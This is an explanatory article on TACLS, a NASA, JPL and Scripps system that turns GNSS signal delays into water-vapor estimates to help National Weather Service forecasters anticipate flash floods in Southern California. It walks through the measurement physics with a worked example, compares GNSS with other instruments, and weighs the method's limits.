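# TACLS, the NASA-funded machine learning system for flash flood warnings

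## Flash flood warnings and the origin of TACLS

The Transient Artifact and Continuous Learning System (TACLS) is software that looks for signs of coming flash floods in the delays that water vapor causes in navigation satellite signals, and displays the results to forecasters at the US National Weather Service. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography at the University of California, San Diego, built it with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the Weather Service, which is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). On 30 March 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the system would soon help meteorologists track severe weather, and described a trial run on the floods that struck California in Christmas week of 2025. On 16 June, NASA (2026) reported that in simulations with storms from 2017 to 2023, TACLS captured 93% of the flash flood warnings that the Weather Service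 had issued. The software marks places where unusual moisture may lead to flash flooding, but it does not issue warnings, and a forecaster decides how to respond.

### Flash floods and the notices for them

A flash flood generally develops within six hours of its immediate cause, according to the National Weather Service's *Flood Related Hazards* (2025). Intense rain from thunderstorms is among the most common causes, and steep, rocky or paved ground worsens the flooding because it absorbs little water. A mountain creek that is normally six inches deep can rise to ten feet in less than an hour. In a river flood, a river rises over its banks more slowly, for example after heavy rain or rapid snowmelt. The Weather Service tracks river floods at forecast points, each with a flood stage (the water level at which flooding begins), and can often warn of them hours or days ahead.

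Some flash floods occur regardless of the current weather, when a dam or levee fails or a jam of ice or debris forces a stream out of its bed. Measurements of atmospheric moisture cannot predict these floods. Even when rain is the cause, the flood may occur some distance from where the rain fell. This is especially common in the western United States, where a storm upstream can fill a dry channel.

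The National Weather Service issues several kinds of flood notices. TACLS deals mainly with one of them, the flash flood warning. The table draws on the agency's *Weather Forecast Office Water Resources Products Specification* (2021), the rulebook for local forecast offices, and on its plain-language guide for the public.

| Notice | Purpose | Likelihood | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood watch or flash flood watch | Conditions favor flooding; people should prepare | About 50 to 80% | Typically 6 to 48 hours before the event |
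| Flash flood warning | Flooding threatens life and property in a mapped area; people should act at once | Over 80%, or flooding already under way | From shortly before the flood until dangerous flooding should end |
| Flood advisory | High streams or standing water will cause trouble, but less urgently than a warning implies | Over 80%, or already occurring | Generally runs for 6 to 24 hours after issue |

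Mullusky (2021) announced in *Implementation of the Consolidation and/or Reformatting of Flood Watches, Warnings and Advisories* that from November 2021 the Weather Service would merge most flash flood watches into a single "Flood Watch". The older name is still used for dam failures and similar causes, and for rain on burned or landslide-prone ground. A flash flood watch from 2013 can therefore be the same kind of notice as a flood watch from 2025. The name "flash flood warning" did not change.

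A warning has an end time and covers a polygon that the forecaster draws on a map. Its tags give the source of the evidence and the expected damage. The tag "radar indicated" means that radar and the surrounding weather support the warning but nobody has confirmed a flood. Any system that learns from past warnings is therefore learning from forecasters' judgments, which do not prove that flooding occurred.

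### How a forecaster decides today

In the KPBS radio interview *Can San Diego handle extreme flooding?* (2025), Alex Tardy, who had retired from the Weather Service's San Diego office a few months earlier, described how forecasters usually warn the public about floods. Several days ahead, they tell people to expect heavy rain. One or two days ahead, they may issue a flood watch. Up to this point they rely on weather models, which calculate the future state of the atmosphere from current observations. When the storm begins, they turn to radar, which estimates rainfall from the radio waves that raindrops reflect, and they issue a warning when the rainfall passes the threshold for a given creek or district.

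The National Research Council's *Flash Flood Forecasting Over Complex Terrain* (2005) documented much the same sequence two decades earlier at the Los Angeles-Oxnard office. Software there tracked storm cells on radar and projected their movement over the next hour. A river forecast center in Sacramento and the Ventura County Watershed Protection District supplied thresholds for the rate or amount of rain that would cause flooding at a given place. Forecasters compared these thresholds with the rain they expected. Reports from rain gauges, stream gauges and about 600 trained spotters then helped them determine how much rain had fallen and where flooding had begun.

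Thresholds vary widely over short distances. In Ventura County's list for 23 February 2004, rain of more than half an inch an hour could set off mud and debris flows in recently burned areas. Slightly heavier rain, above 0.6 inches an hour for thirty minutes, could flood part of Oxnard. Lower Calleguas Creek might flood only after more than eight inches in a day. The threshold is low for burned slopes because fire removes the plants that slow the water and can leave soil that sheds rain. Forecasters call such ground a burn scar and watch it separately for years.

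Two flash flood warnings issued on 24 December 2025, the same week as NASA's trial run, were based on rain that instruments had already detected. At 5:56 a.m. the Los Angeles/Oxnard office of the National Weather Service (2025) issued a warning for part of Los Angeles County that ran until noon. It cited radar and automated gauges, expected 0.5 to 1.25 inches of rain an hour, and said that debris flows were possible on and near the Bridge burn scar. Two hours later the San Diego office of the National Weather Service (2025) issued a warning, based on radar, for part of San Bernardino County until 1 p.m. One to two inches of rain had already fallen there, and another three to six were possible.

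The official criteria have a similar emphasis. Under the National Weather Service's specification, a forecaster may issue a warning if someone has reported flash flooding, if radar, gauges or satellites show rain capable of causing it, or if a hydrologic model (a calculation of how rain turns into streamflow) points to flooding on small streams. But a forecaster may also issue one if "local monitoring and prediction tools indicate flash flooding is likely". TACLS would fit this last criterion without any change to the rules.

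The National Research Council found that some streams around Los Angeles can flood as little as ten minutes after heavy rain begins, and that the delay exceeds two hours only at the mouths of the major rivers. In most places, a forecaster who wants to give the public an hour's notice therefore has to issue the warning about an hour before the heavy rain starts. The Los Angeles-Oxnard office usually issued its warnings while the heaviest rain bands were still offshore. Such a warning depends on a forecast of where the rain will go and how hard it will fall, and an early, independent sign that moisture is building up over land could improve that forecast. The main question about TACLS is whether GNSS data provide such a sign early enough.

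Forecasters also have limited attention during a storm. NASA presents the software as a way to find evidence that meteorologists might miss while working through large amounts of data. Tardy told KPBS in July 2025 that the Weather Service had lost about 600 employees in a few months, on top of existing vacancies, and put the nationwide shortage at 15 to 20% of staff.

### Why Southern California is hard

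The land around Los Angeles rises from sea level to 10,500 feet within about 50 miles. The National Research Council noted that some of the area's mountain chains run nearly east to west, almost at right angles to the moist southerly winds of approaching winter storms. The air cools as it climbs the mountains and drops its rain. Mountain sites have received more than 24 inches in 24 hours. Even with many rain gauges, measurements cover only a small fraction of the region and may have missed the largest storms entirely. The land farther inland is desert, where channels can stay dry for months and then flood from a storm miles away.

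Moisture in the air has been even harder to observe. Weather balloons carry instruments that measure humidity directly. According to NASA's *GPS Sensor Web Helps Forecasters Warn of Monsoon Flash Floods*, forecasters in Southern California used to rely on balloons from San Diego and three sites outside the state: Yuma, Phoenix and Las Vegas. The balloons reported twice a day, about 12 hours apart, but a flash flood develops within six hours. A surge of moisture could also pass between the sites undetected, and there were few observations from Mexico, where much of the summer moisture comes from.

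Three kinds of storm bring rain to the region by different routes. One is the atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of moist air that carries water vapor from the tropical or subtropical Pacific. Atmospheric rivers occur mostly in the rainy season, from November through March. They are large enough for weather models to forecast days in advance, but small changes in where the band comes ashore and how long it stays determine which valleys flood.

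Summer monsoon storms are thunderstorms that grow in moist air from the Gulf of California and the Gulf of Mexico after the winds reverse for the season. In Southern California, they occur from July until mid-September. They are smaller and more erratic than winter storms. A single cloudburst can send a torrent through a dry gulch miles downstream. NASA described the monsoon as perhaps the least understood weather pattern in the United States.

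The rarest of these storms is the remnant of a tropical cyclone, a rotating storm that forms over warm ocean water and is called a hurricane when its winds are strong enough. The winds weaken over cooler water or land, but very moist air from the storm can travel farther and produce heavy rain. The TACLS researchers use the example of Tropical Storm Hilary, which reached Southern California in August 2023.

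Because all three bring unusual amounts of water vapor over the region, a single kind of measurement might be useful for all of them. But they differ in season, size and speed, so a tool that works for a broad winter storm may do poorly on an isolated summer thunderstorm.

### Where the data come from

In its June announcement, NASA wrote that TACLS uses data from "continuously operating satellite networks". The data come from ground stations that receive signals from navigation satellites, not weather satellites. These navigation satellites belong to GPS and its counterparts, known collectively as GNSS (Global Navigation Satellite System), and broadcast timed radio signals. Each ground station is a permanent receiver, usually one that geophysicists installed to measure movements of the Earth's crust. Water vapor slightly delays the signals on their way down, and the researchers can use the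 delay to work out how much vapor lies above the station.

NASA had been clearer in March, when it referred to three decades of "GNSS ground station data". Route Fifty's *Repurposing technology* (2014) had earlier made a different mistake, describing stations that bounce signals off satellites. The stations don't transmit to the satellites. In the same article, Angelyn Moore of JPL correctly explains that the receiver measures how long a signal takes to travel from the satellite to the antenna.

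Forecasters still routinely use weather satellites, along with radar, gauges and models. SOPAC, the Scripps center that hosts the project's web page, describes the GNSS data as an independent source of evidence that complements these tools.

### From earthquakes to flood warnings

Because Southern California has earthquakes, researchers set up a dense network of ground stations there in the 1990s to study movements of the crust. In 2008, a project began there to detect seismic activity more efficiently through data fusion, which means combining measurements from different instruments. According to NASA, Yehuda Bock, a Scripps researcher and the principal investigator of TACLS, traces the system to that work.

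Bock turned to weather in 2011, working with Moore and forecasters at the Weather Service offices in San Diego and Oxnard. Geophysicists were already estimating the delay from water vapor, because they have to remove it to fix a station's position precisely. "When we solve for position, we automatically have to solve for the delay", Moore told NASA. She proposed giving these estimates to meteorologists and brought in the forecast offices.

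NASA's Earth Science Technology Office funded a four-year project that began in mid-2012 and served both purposes. Scripps fitted stations with accelerometers, which record shaking, in the hope of giving people 30 to 90 seconds of warning before an earthquake's strongest shaking. For weather forecasting, the team linked more of the region's stations to a national network that NOAA had used since the early 2000s to supply moisture estimates every half hour. Moore, Gutman and colleagues (2013) reported about 27 added stations in *GPS Estimates of Integrated Precipitable Water Aid Weather Forecasters*; NASA reported 37. The two forecast offices began using the denser data in the monsoon seasons of 2012 and 2013. In July 2013, San Diego forecasters used it to track a surge of moisture before a flash flood watch. One of them was Ivory Small, the office's science and operations officer, who became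 a co-investigator on TACLS.

At that stage, forecasters interpreted the moisture readings on their own. TACLS adds a trained model to analyze the readings for the forecaster. According to NASA, the team realized that machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, could both track a storm and indicate when conditions resembled those in which forecasters had issued warnings. To do this, the researchers combined thirty years of station data with separate records of atmospheric rivers, heavy precipitation and flash flood warnings. Umaa Rebbapragada, a co-investigator who leads JPL's Machine Learning and Instrument Autonomy group, considered the combined data set one of the project's main benefits because scientists seldom have past measurements labeled with the events that accompanied them.

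Forecasters see the output on a map called MGViz. Joe Roberts, a co-investigator who leads JPL's Science and Geospatial Visualization group, told NASA that the map highlights areas where flash flooding may occur. MGViz is built on JPL software that was first used for NASA's Mars missions.

NASA's Earth Science Technology Office funds TACLS through its Advanced Information Systems Technology program. SOPAC attributes the flash flood model to another project, MEaSUREs ESESES, which is part of a NASA program for long-term Earth science data records. It describes TACLS as the framework that receives the model's output. In its announcements, NASA treats the model and TACLS as one system.

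NASA wrote in March that the Weather Service was already integrating the software into its forecasting systems for Southern California, and in June that meteorologists were still working to incorporate it. Neither announcement gives a date for routine use or an example of a warning that a forecaster issued with help from TACLS.

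## How delayed navigation signals measure water vapor

GNSS meteorology estimates the moisture in the air from the delay of navigation signals. As Vaquero-Martinez and Anton recount in *Review on the Role of GNSS Meteorology in Monitoring Water Vapor* (2021), Michael Bevis and colleagues proposed the method in 1992, before GPS had its full set of satellites. It was appealing partly because it was inexpensive, since most of the receivers were already in place for navigation and geophysics. Converting a signal's travel time to a depth of water takes several steps, most of which remove delays not caused by vapor.

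### From travel time to delay

A navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a code that lets a receiver measure the signal's travel time. Multiplying that time by the speed of light gives a distance called the pseudorange, because it is slightly off from the true distance. In *Measuring Precipitable Water Vapor through Dual-Band GPS at Rubin Observatory*, Weyant, Wood-Vasey and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to errors in the satellite and receiver clocks, delays in the atmosphere, reflections from nearby objects, and noise in the receiver. The astronomers set up a receiver on a Chilean mountain because water vapor absorbs some of the light before it reaches their telescope.

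The code alone is too coarse for measuring vapor, so receivers also track the carrier, the radio wave that transports the code. They can measure the carrier's position to a few millimeters, roughly a hundred times more precisely than the code's. But because every cycle of the wave looks the same, the receiver cannot measure how many whole cycles, each about 19 cm long on the main GPS frequency, lay between it and the satellite when tracking began. The software has to estimate that number along with the other unknowns. If the receiver loses the signal for a moment, the count changes by an unknown amount (a "cycle slip"), and an uncorrected slip can look like a sudden change in the atmosphere.

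The next step removes the delay from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. This delay depends on the frequency of the signal, while the lower atmosphere delays all GPS frequencies equally. GPS satellites broadcast on 1575.42 and 1227.60 MHz, among other frequencies. The ionospheric delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a delay of 5 m on the first is about 8.2 m on the second. If R1 and R2 are the distances measured at frequencies f1 and f2, the following combination cancels it:

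R = (f1² · R1 − f2² · R2) / (f1² − f2²)

With the two GPS frequencies, this works out to 2.546 · R1 − 1.546 · R2. The 5 m and 8.2 m delays cancel once they are multiplied by these factors. The true distance is left unchanged because it is the same in both measurements and 2.546 minus 1.546 is 1. According to Weyant and colleagues, a two-frequency receiver can remove 99.9% of the ionospheric delay.

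Once the software has also corrected the satellites' clocks and orbits, the main atmospheric delay left is that of the troposphere, the lowest layer, where weather happens. The software can separate this delay from errors in the station's clock or position because each affects the measured distances differently. A clock error adds the same amount to the distance of every satellite. An error in the station's height matters most for a satellite overhead. The tropospheric delay is largest for satellites near the horizon, whose signals cross much more air. The software needs at least five satellites in view to solve for the station's three coordinates, its clock error and the delay, and modern receivers typically track twelve or more.

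To combine satellites at different heights in the sky, analysts convert each delay to its equivalent for a satellite straight overhead, at the zenith. Moore, Small and colleagues (2015), in *National Weather Service Forecasters Use GPS Precipitable Water Vapor*, give the equation behind the Southern California data:

TD(θ) = ZHD · mh(θ) + ZWD · mw(θ)

Here TD is the total tropospheric delay of one signal, and θ is the angle between the satellite and the vertical. ZHD is the zenith hydrostatic delay, which depends on the weight of the air above the station. ZWD is the zenith wet delay, which depends on the water vapor. The mapping functions mh and mw are the factors by which each delay grows as the satellite sinks toward the horizon. Both equal 1 at the zenith and roughly 2 at 60° from it. They differ slightly near the horizon because vapor lies lower in the atmosphere than the rest of the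 air. The zenith total delay, or ZTD, is the sum of ZHD and ZWD. At sea level it is usually about 2.5 m, which is equivalent to a delay of about eight billionths of a second.

The software updates its estimate every few minutes. A station on bedrock hardly moves from one day to the next, so the software can hold its position constant and let the wet delay change. Analysts choose how fast the delay may change. Weyant and colleagues allowed for a typical change of 5 mm over an hour in Chile. Elgered, Ning and colleagues allowed for 10 mm at Swedish stations in *On the information content in linear horizontal delay gradients* (2018). A tight setting suppresses noise, but it can also dampen a real surge of moisture that a flood forecaster wants to catch.

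### From delay to water

About 90% of the tropospheric delay comes from dry gas and is fairly easy to correct, according to EarthScope's *A GPS “error” could help power short-term rain forecasts*. The correction is easy because a barometer on the ground measures the weight of all the air above it. Weyant and colleagues use a standard formula from 1972:

ZHD = 0.0022767 · Ps / (1 − 0.00266 · cos 2φ − 0.00028 · H)

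Ps is the air pressure at the station in hectopascals (hPa), φ is the latitude, and H is the height in kilometers. The result is in meters. The two small terms in the denominator account for how gravity varies with latitude and height.

Subtracting ZHD from the zenith total delay leaves the wet delay. Water vapor has an outsized effect on radio waves because a water molecule has a permanent electric charge imbalance, positive at one end and negative at the other. The other gases in the air have none. The last step turns the wet delay into precipitable water, the depth of liquid water that would result if all the vapor above the station condensed:

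PW = Π · ZWD

Π = 10⁶ / [ρ · Rv · (k3 / Tm + k2′)]

PW is precipitable water, in the same unit of length as ZWD, and Π is a number without units. ρ is the density of liquid water, 1,000 kg per cubic meter, and Rv is the gas constant of water vapor, 461.4 joules per kilogram per kelvin. The constants k3 (3,739 K² per pascal) and k2′ (0.221 K per pascal) come from laboratory measurements and describe how strongly vapor slows radio waves. Tm is the mean temperature of the vapor overhead, weighted toward the heights where most of the vapor is. The formula includes Tm because a given amount of vapor delays the signal more when the vapor is cold.

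A ground station cannot measure Tm. Bevis and colleagues found a substitute by comparing 8,718 weather balloon profiles from across the United States with the surface temperature Ts, both in kelvins:

Tm ≈ 70.2 + 0.72 · Ts

### A worked example

For example, a station at sea level and 33° north, about the latitude of San Diego, might have a pressure of 1,000 hPa and a surface temperature of 303 K (30 °C). In this example, the software calculates a zenith total delay of 2.510 m.

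| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrostatic delay | 0.0022767 × 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.00266 × cos 66°) | 2.279 m |
| Wet delay | 2.510 m − 2.279 m | 0.231 m |
| Mean vapor temperature | 70.2 + 0.72 × 303 | 288.4 K |
| Conversion factor Π | 10⁶ ÷ [1,000 × 461.4 × (3,739 ÷ 288.4 + 0.221)] | 0.164 |
| Precipitable water | 0.164 × 231 mm | 37.9 mm |

As a quick check, each millimeter of precipitable water delays the signal by about 6 mm, so 38 mm would delay it by about 228 mm, close to the 231 mm wet delay. The wet delay is 9% of the total, consistent with EarthScope's rule of thumb. The 38 mm of precipitable water is slightly above 35 mm, which local forecasters treat as enough moisture for heavy monsoon rain.

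If the barometer reads 1 hPa too high, the calculated hydrostatic delay is 2.3 mm too large, the wet delay is 2.3 mm too small, and the precipitable water is 0.37 mm too low, an error of 1%. That is harmless, but the error grows in proportion to the pressure error. If a storm lowers the pressure by 10 hPa and the calculation still uses the old value, the result is 3.7 mm too low, and part of the storm's moisture is missing from the data as it arrives. Weyant and colleagues estimated that, at the Chilean site, an uncorrected height difference of 10 m between barometer and antenna changes the result by a third of a millimeter.

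A barometer at the station is the best source of pressure data, but many geophysical stations have no weather instruments. In the Atacama Desert, precipitable water calculated with barometer readings differed on average by only 0.05 mm from the measurements of a radiometer, an instrument that measures the faint radiation of water vapor. The difference was larger when the correction came from a weather model, according to *Precipitable water vapour measurement using GNSS data in the Atacama Desert* (2023). In 2015 Moore and colleagues planned to add low-cost pressure and temperature sensors to more of the Southern California stations.

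Temperature matters less. The formula that estimates Tm from surface temperature is off by about 4.7 K on average, according to Vaquero-Martinez and Anton. That error would shift the result in the example by 0.6 mm.

SOPAC lists the zenith wet delay and the horizontal gradients among TACLS's inputs, so the system does not need the final conversion to precipitable water. Forecasters know precipitable water from balloons and weather models. It is nearly proportional to the wet delay, so a surge in precipitable water also appears in the wet delay.

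### What precipitable water leaves out

Precipitable water is the total water vapor in a column of air, so it doesn't measure how close the air is to forming a cloud. It differs from relative humidity, which compares the vapor in the air with the most that air could hold at that temperature. A cold, foggy morning can have a relative humidity of 100% and still have less water overhead than a hot desert afternoon at 20%. Precipitable water also differs from the mixing ratio, which gives the grams of vapor per gram of dry air at one height.

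The conversion treats the whole wet delay as vapor, so it does not measure clouds separately. Cloud droplets and ice add a little to the delay, but they generally contain far less water than the vapor around them.

Precipitable water is also not a forecast of rainfall. A column with 38 mm of precipitable water may produce no rain if nothing lifts and cools the air, or much more than 38 mm if winds keep bringing in new vapor. The mountain gauges near Los Angeles that collected more than 24 inches in a day caught about sixteen times as much water as the column in the example contains. Rain does not necessarily dry out the column. At an observatory in Pittsburgh where Weyant and colleagues first tested their receiver, precipitable water rose from about 15 to 30 mm on 3 April 2025, even though 0.84 inches (21 mm) of rain fell that day.

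A reading that is normal at one station can be unusual at another. A mountain station has less air above it than a coastal one, and so usually less vapor. At the Chilean site, about 2,700 m above sea level, precipitable water averaged only 3.0 mm in spring and 5.4 mm in summer. In terrain as steep as Southern California's, a reading is more useful when compared with what is normal for its station.

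### Moisture to one side of the station

The mapping equation assumes that the air is the same in every direction. This is often untrue in Southern California, with the ocean on one side and desert on the other. Thundathil, Zus and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation of global navigation satellite system (GNSS) zenith delays and tropospheric gradients*, use a version with an extra term for the difference:

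T(e, a) = mh(e) · ZHD + mw(e) · ZWD + mg(e) · [N · cos a + E · sin a]

T is again the delay of one signal. The angle e is the satellite's elevation above the horizon, and a is its compass direction, measured clockwise from north. N and E are the north and east gradients, in millimeters, and mg is their mapping function.

When the air south of a station is moister than the air to the north, signals from southern satellites arrive later than expected from the zenith delay alone, and signals from northern satellites arrive earlier. The north gradient N is then negative. The effect is strongest near the horizon. A common form of mg is approximately 1 / (sin e · tan e), which is about 30 at an elevation of 10°. At that elevation, a gradient of 1 mm lengthens the delay by about 30 mm on one side of the sky and shortens it by about 30 mm on the other.

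Thundathil and colleagues review earlier studies that found that gradients typically point from dry toward moist air. Pressure differences also produce gradients, but mainly across whole weather systems. Elgered and colleagues explain that large gradients over a few kilometers come mostly from water vapor. They cite amplitudes of 3 to 4 mm as a weather front passed over Germany. If the vapor thins out with height over a typical scale of about 2 km, such a gradient corresponds to a difference of 5 to 7 mm of precipitable water across 20 km.

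For a flood forecaster, this means a station can detect moist air before it is overhead. The gradient may swing toward an approaching surge of moisture while the wet delay is still steady. But a gradient gives only a direction and a strength, not the distance to the moist air. The equation also assumes a steady slope, though the real boundary may be sharp.

Gradients are also harder to measure than the zenith delay. Elgered and colleagues compared four years of GPS gradients with those from a radiometer at the same site in Sweden. The correlation was 0.8 in months with large gradients, typically the warmer and more humid ones, but only 0.3 in months with small gradients. The result is encouraging for the summer monsoon but harder to apply to California's winter storms, which are far moister than Swedish winter weather.

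Thundathil and colleagues tested what gradients add by feeding them into a weather model of central Europe for May and June 2013. Zenith delays and gradients from about 110 stations improved the model's humidity about as much as zenith delays alone from about 250, so the gradients partly made up for the missing stations. The benefit may be smaller in Southern California, where the network is denser than either of these and neighboring stations already provide some of the same information.

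### Accuracy and speed

Under good conditions, the measurement is accurate to about a millimeter. Weyant and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 1 mm in Chile, with random scatter of 0.4 mm. *Analysis of the accuracy of GNSS inferred precipitable water vapour* (Frans, Backes and colleagues, 2025) compared a station in Namibia with a radiometer next to it. After the researchers discarded about 5% of the readings as faulty, the two instruments agreed to within 0.34 mm on average, with a scatter of 1.3 mm and a correlation of 98%. A temperature formula for the site cut the average difference to 0.15 mm, but the researchers derived the formula using the same radiometer, so the improvement is not independent evidence.

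Astronomers chose both sites because they are dry. Errors in Tm matter more in moist air because the resulting error in the vapor estimate scales with the amount of vapor. Vaquero-Martinez and Anton report typical differences of 2 to 4 mm between GNSS and weather balloon measurements. These differences include errors in the balloon measurements and the effect of the balloons drifting away from the station.

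The 38 mm of precipitable water in the worked example has an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 mm, which falls between the figures above. This estimate combines the 4.7 K error in Tm, an error of about 2 mm in the hydrostatic delay, and an error of 8 mm in the zenith total delay. Thundathil and colleagues assumed the 8 mm error, which is within the usual range for operational forecasting. The moisture changes of interest are much larger. In Pittsburgh, precipitable water sometimes changed by more than 20 mm in a day.

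The most precise data on satellite orbits and clocks become available weeks after the measurement, so a warning system has to use faster, less exact versions. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Vaquero-Martinez and Anton cite a comparison in which near-real-time and final values of precipitable water differed by less than 1 mm.

TACLS receives a new value from each station every five minutes, compared with every half hour in the earlier project. SOPAC lists a latency of 15 to 30 minutes between a measurement and its availability, and NASA writes that the system produces forecasts "in as little as fifteen minutes". Transmission accounts for little of this delay. By 2015 about 600 stations in the western United States were already sending raw measurements in less than a second, according to Moore and colleagues, who expected better sensors to make vapor estimates available within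 a few minutes.

A delay of 15 to 30 minutes is acceptable for tracking a moisture surge over several hours. It is long for the fastest streams near Los Angeles, where the data can help only if moisture builds up well before the rain.

### Balloons, radar and satellites

The other instruments available to forecasters measure different things. The table summarizes how they compare.

| Instrument | What it measures | Timing and coverage | Main weakness |
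|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS ground station | Total vapor above the station | Every 5 minutes; 20 to 40 km apart in much of Southern California | No vertical profile; none over the ocean |
| Weather balloon | Temperature, humidity and wind at each height | Usually every 12 hours, from a handful of sites | Misses surges between launches and between sites |
| Weather radar | Echoes from rain, snow and hail | Every few minutes over a wide area | Detects no vapor; mountains block the beam |
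| Satellite sounder | Vapor, from radiation that reaches space | Land and sea, with gaps between passes | Coarse; can miss moisture near the ground |
| Ground-based radiometer | Vapor and cloud, from the radiation they emit | Every few minutes, but few sites | Fails in rain |

Balloons remain the standard for measuring the vertical structure of the atmosphere, but on the afternoon of 18 July 2013 they could not show where the moist air ended between Yuma, Arizona, and San Diego. Moore and colleagues report that a balloon measured 44 mm of precipitable water at Yuma while another measured 13 mm at San Diego. Yuma's launches were also irregular because they served an Army proving ground, and the results took about two hours to reach forecasters. About 20 GNSS stations stood within 100 km of the Mexican border.

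Radar gives the most detail once rain has formed, but it does not detect moist air without rain, and it can miss rain in mountains. Gleydura, a graduate student at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, pointed out that in the southern Appalachians, ridges block the radar beam and its resolution falls with distance. A GNSS receiver on the far side of a ridge can still receive signals from satellites overhead.

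Satellites cover the ocean, where atmospheric rivers and tropical storms pick up their moisture and there are no ground stations. The Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University combines data from many low-orbit satellites into maps of precipitable water, including one that separates it by layer. Weather Service forecasters used CIRA's products through the night of the Texas flood of 4 July 2025, according to its *Understanding flood danger both imminent and in the future*. The maps are better suited to tracking a broad stream of moisture than to measuring the moisture over a single canyon. Moore and colleagues found that fast surges of moisture at low and middle levels over Southern California were particularly hard to detect with satellites, radar or surface humidity readings.

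A ground-based radiometer comes closest to doing the same job as a GNSS station, but raindrops emit radiation that distorts its readings. Elgered and colleagues had to discard all the data their radiometer collected during rain. Rain has little effect on GNSS signals, which is a considerable advantage for flood forecasters because the moisture supply matters as much during a storm as before it.

### Where the measurement falls short

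The main limitation is that a station produces only one total for the whole column of air. The same precipitable water can come from moist air near the ground, which can feed a thunderstorm, or from vapor spread through the upper levels, which may do little. Researchers have tried to recover the vertical structure with tomography, which divides the air into boxes and estimates the vapor in each from many crossing signal paths. Almost no signals pass through some boxes, so analysts have to fill in the result with assumptions, often from past balloon profiles. SOPAC does not list such profiles among the model's inputs.

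The "column" of air being measured is actually an inverted cone, because stations receive signals from as low as 7° above the horizon. At a height of 2 km, the cone reaches about 16 km from the station in every direction. This suits a broad atmospheric river, but a summer thunderstorm may be only a few kilometers wide, and its moisture can be averaged with the drier air around it or fall between two stations. The geophysicists who chose the sites also did not select them to monitor flood-prone canyons.

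Different software can produce different results from the same signals. Weyant and colleagues compared their processing with that of the International GNSS Service, a worldwide group that publishes reference data, at ten stations in May 2025. At the three stations in Southern California, the total delays typically differed by 7 to 9 mm, or 1.2 to 1.5 mm of precipitable water. Tides can also cause errors on the coast. The weight of the moving ocean bends the crust slightly, and if the software doesn't correct for this, the estimated total delay can be off by up to a centimeter.

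Seasonal differences between water vapor estimates are harder for forecasters to handle than random scatter. In *Variation of Ground GPS Integrated Precipitable Water Vapor Estimates*, Moore (2015) reported unexpected discrepancies between NOAA's half-hourly values and JPL's five-minute values, which were computed with different software. Moore then compared results from several software packages and mapping functions, found that the differences between them varied with the season, and warned that forecasters could misread these processing effects as weather.

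Changes in method over time can have the same effect. In November 2006, the International GNSS Service changed how it calibrated antennas, which removed an error of 2 to 3 mm in precipitable water at four sites in Spain, as Vaquero-Martinez and Anton describe. They advise analysts to process a long record with the same settings throughout. Otherwise, a step in the thirty years of data that the model learns from can look like a lasting change in moisture. Shorter faults, such as a missed cycle slip, can resemble the sudden surges that TACLS is supposed to find, so the software has to distinguish them.

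## Whether rising water vapor foretells a flash flood

TACLS can help a forecaster only if water vapor gives a reliable sign of the weather to come. The argument for using it has four premises:

1. Heavy rain requires abundant vapor.
2. Vapor often rises before the rain begins.
3. Ground stations record the rise early enough for a forecaster to act.
4. The rise distinguishes days with flash floods from days that are merely humid.

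Rain requires water vapor, and researchers in several countries have found that water vapor levels tend to rise before rain. It is much less certain whether forecasters can use that rise to tell flood days from humid ones, and the number of false alarms they would get depends largely on this.

### Why moisture is not enough

A very low water vapor reading is good evidence against heavy rain, at least until the wind brings in moister air, but a high reading is weaker evidence for it. *How Effective Are Time-Series Models for Precipitation Nowcasting?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compiled hourly records from 140 GNSS stations around the world. The correlation between precipitable water and rainfall was only 0.27, though no other weather variable examined had a stronger positive correlation with rainfall. This figure probably understates the connection, because most hours are dry at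 almost any humidity. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the chance of rain rose considerably once precipitable water passed a threshold.

One factor missing from precipitable water readings is the wind. In an atmospheric river, the mountains do most of the lifting and little of the rain evaporates as it falls. According to Moore and colleagues, heavy rain then depends on how much vapor the wind carries up the slope, which forecasters estimate from precipitable water and the wind about 1 km up. For example, 30 mm of precipitable water is 30 kg of vapor above each square meter. A 20 m/s wind carries 600 kg of vapor per second across each meter of a mountain front. If a fifth of that falls as rain over the next 50 km of slope, the average rate is about 9 mm an hour. A 10 m/s wind would halve the rate, but the station would still measure 30 mm of precipitable water.

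Summer thunderstorms depend more on lift and instability. Air is unstable if a rising parcel stays warmer than its surroundings and so keeps rising. In Southern California, the first storms of the day tend to form along mountain ridges, where winds blowing up opposite slopes meet. The sea breeze and the cool air that spreads out from earlier storms can set off more storms. A low-pressure system high in the atmosphere can make the air less stable and the storms more severe.

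A hot desert afternoon with 45 mm of precipitable water, well above the local guide value of 35 mm, can stay dry if a layer of warm air aloft stops the moist air from rising and forming a storm. An alert based on that reading would be a false alarm even though the measurement is correct. To tell whether such a layer is present, a forecaster needs the temperature at each height, which a GNSS station cannot measure.

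A burn scar can cause the opposite error. On Ventura County's burned slopes, the threshold for debris flows was only half an inch (13 mm) of rain in an hour. If the wind is strong enough, a winter storm can reach that rate with moisture that is ordinary for the season, so software that looks only for unusual moisture could miss the flood. The forecaster has to combine the moisture reading with a map of burned areas and their rainfall thresholds.

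Soil, slope and the speed of the storm matter in the same way. A core of heavy rain 10 km across passes over a canyon in 20 minutes if it moves at 30 km/h. At 10 km/h it takes an hour and drops three times as much water.

### Vapor before the rain

In the second half of 24 April 2018, precipitable water at the Yerucham station in southern Israel more than doubled as a low-pressure system brought in moisture. A stream gauge 12 km to the east recorded three flash floods, on 25, 26 and 27 April. Balloons launched every 12 hours could have missed the start of such a rise. *Flash flood predictions over the Eastern Mediterranean using artificial intelligence techniques* (Reuveni, Asaly and Gottlieb, 2023), which gives this example, also reports that air pressure tended to be lowest about six to eight hours before a flood, though pressure varied more from one flood to another than the vapor did.

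Studies that start from floods and look backward can be misleading. They may show that water vapor rose before nearly every flood, but a forecaster needs to know how often a flood follows a rise. These two rates can differ greatly when floods are rare.

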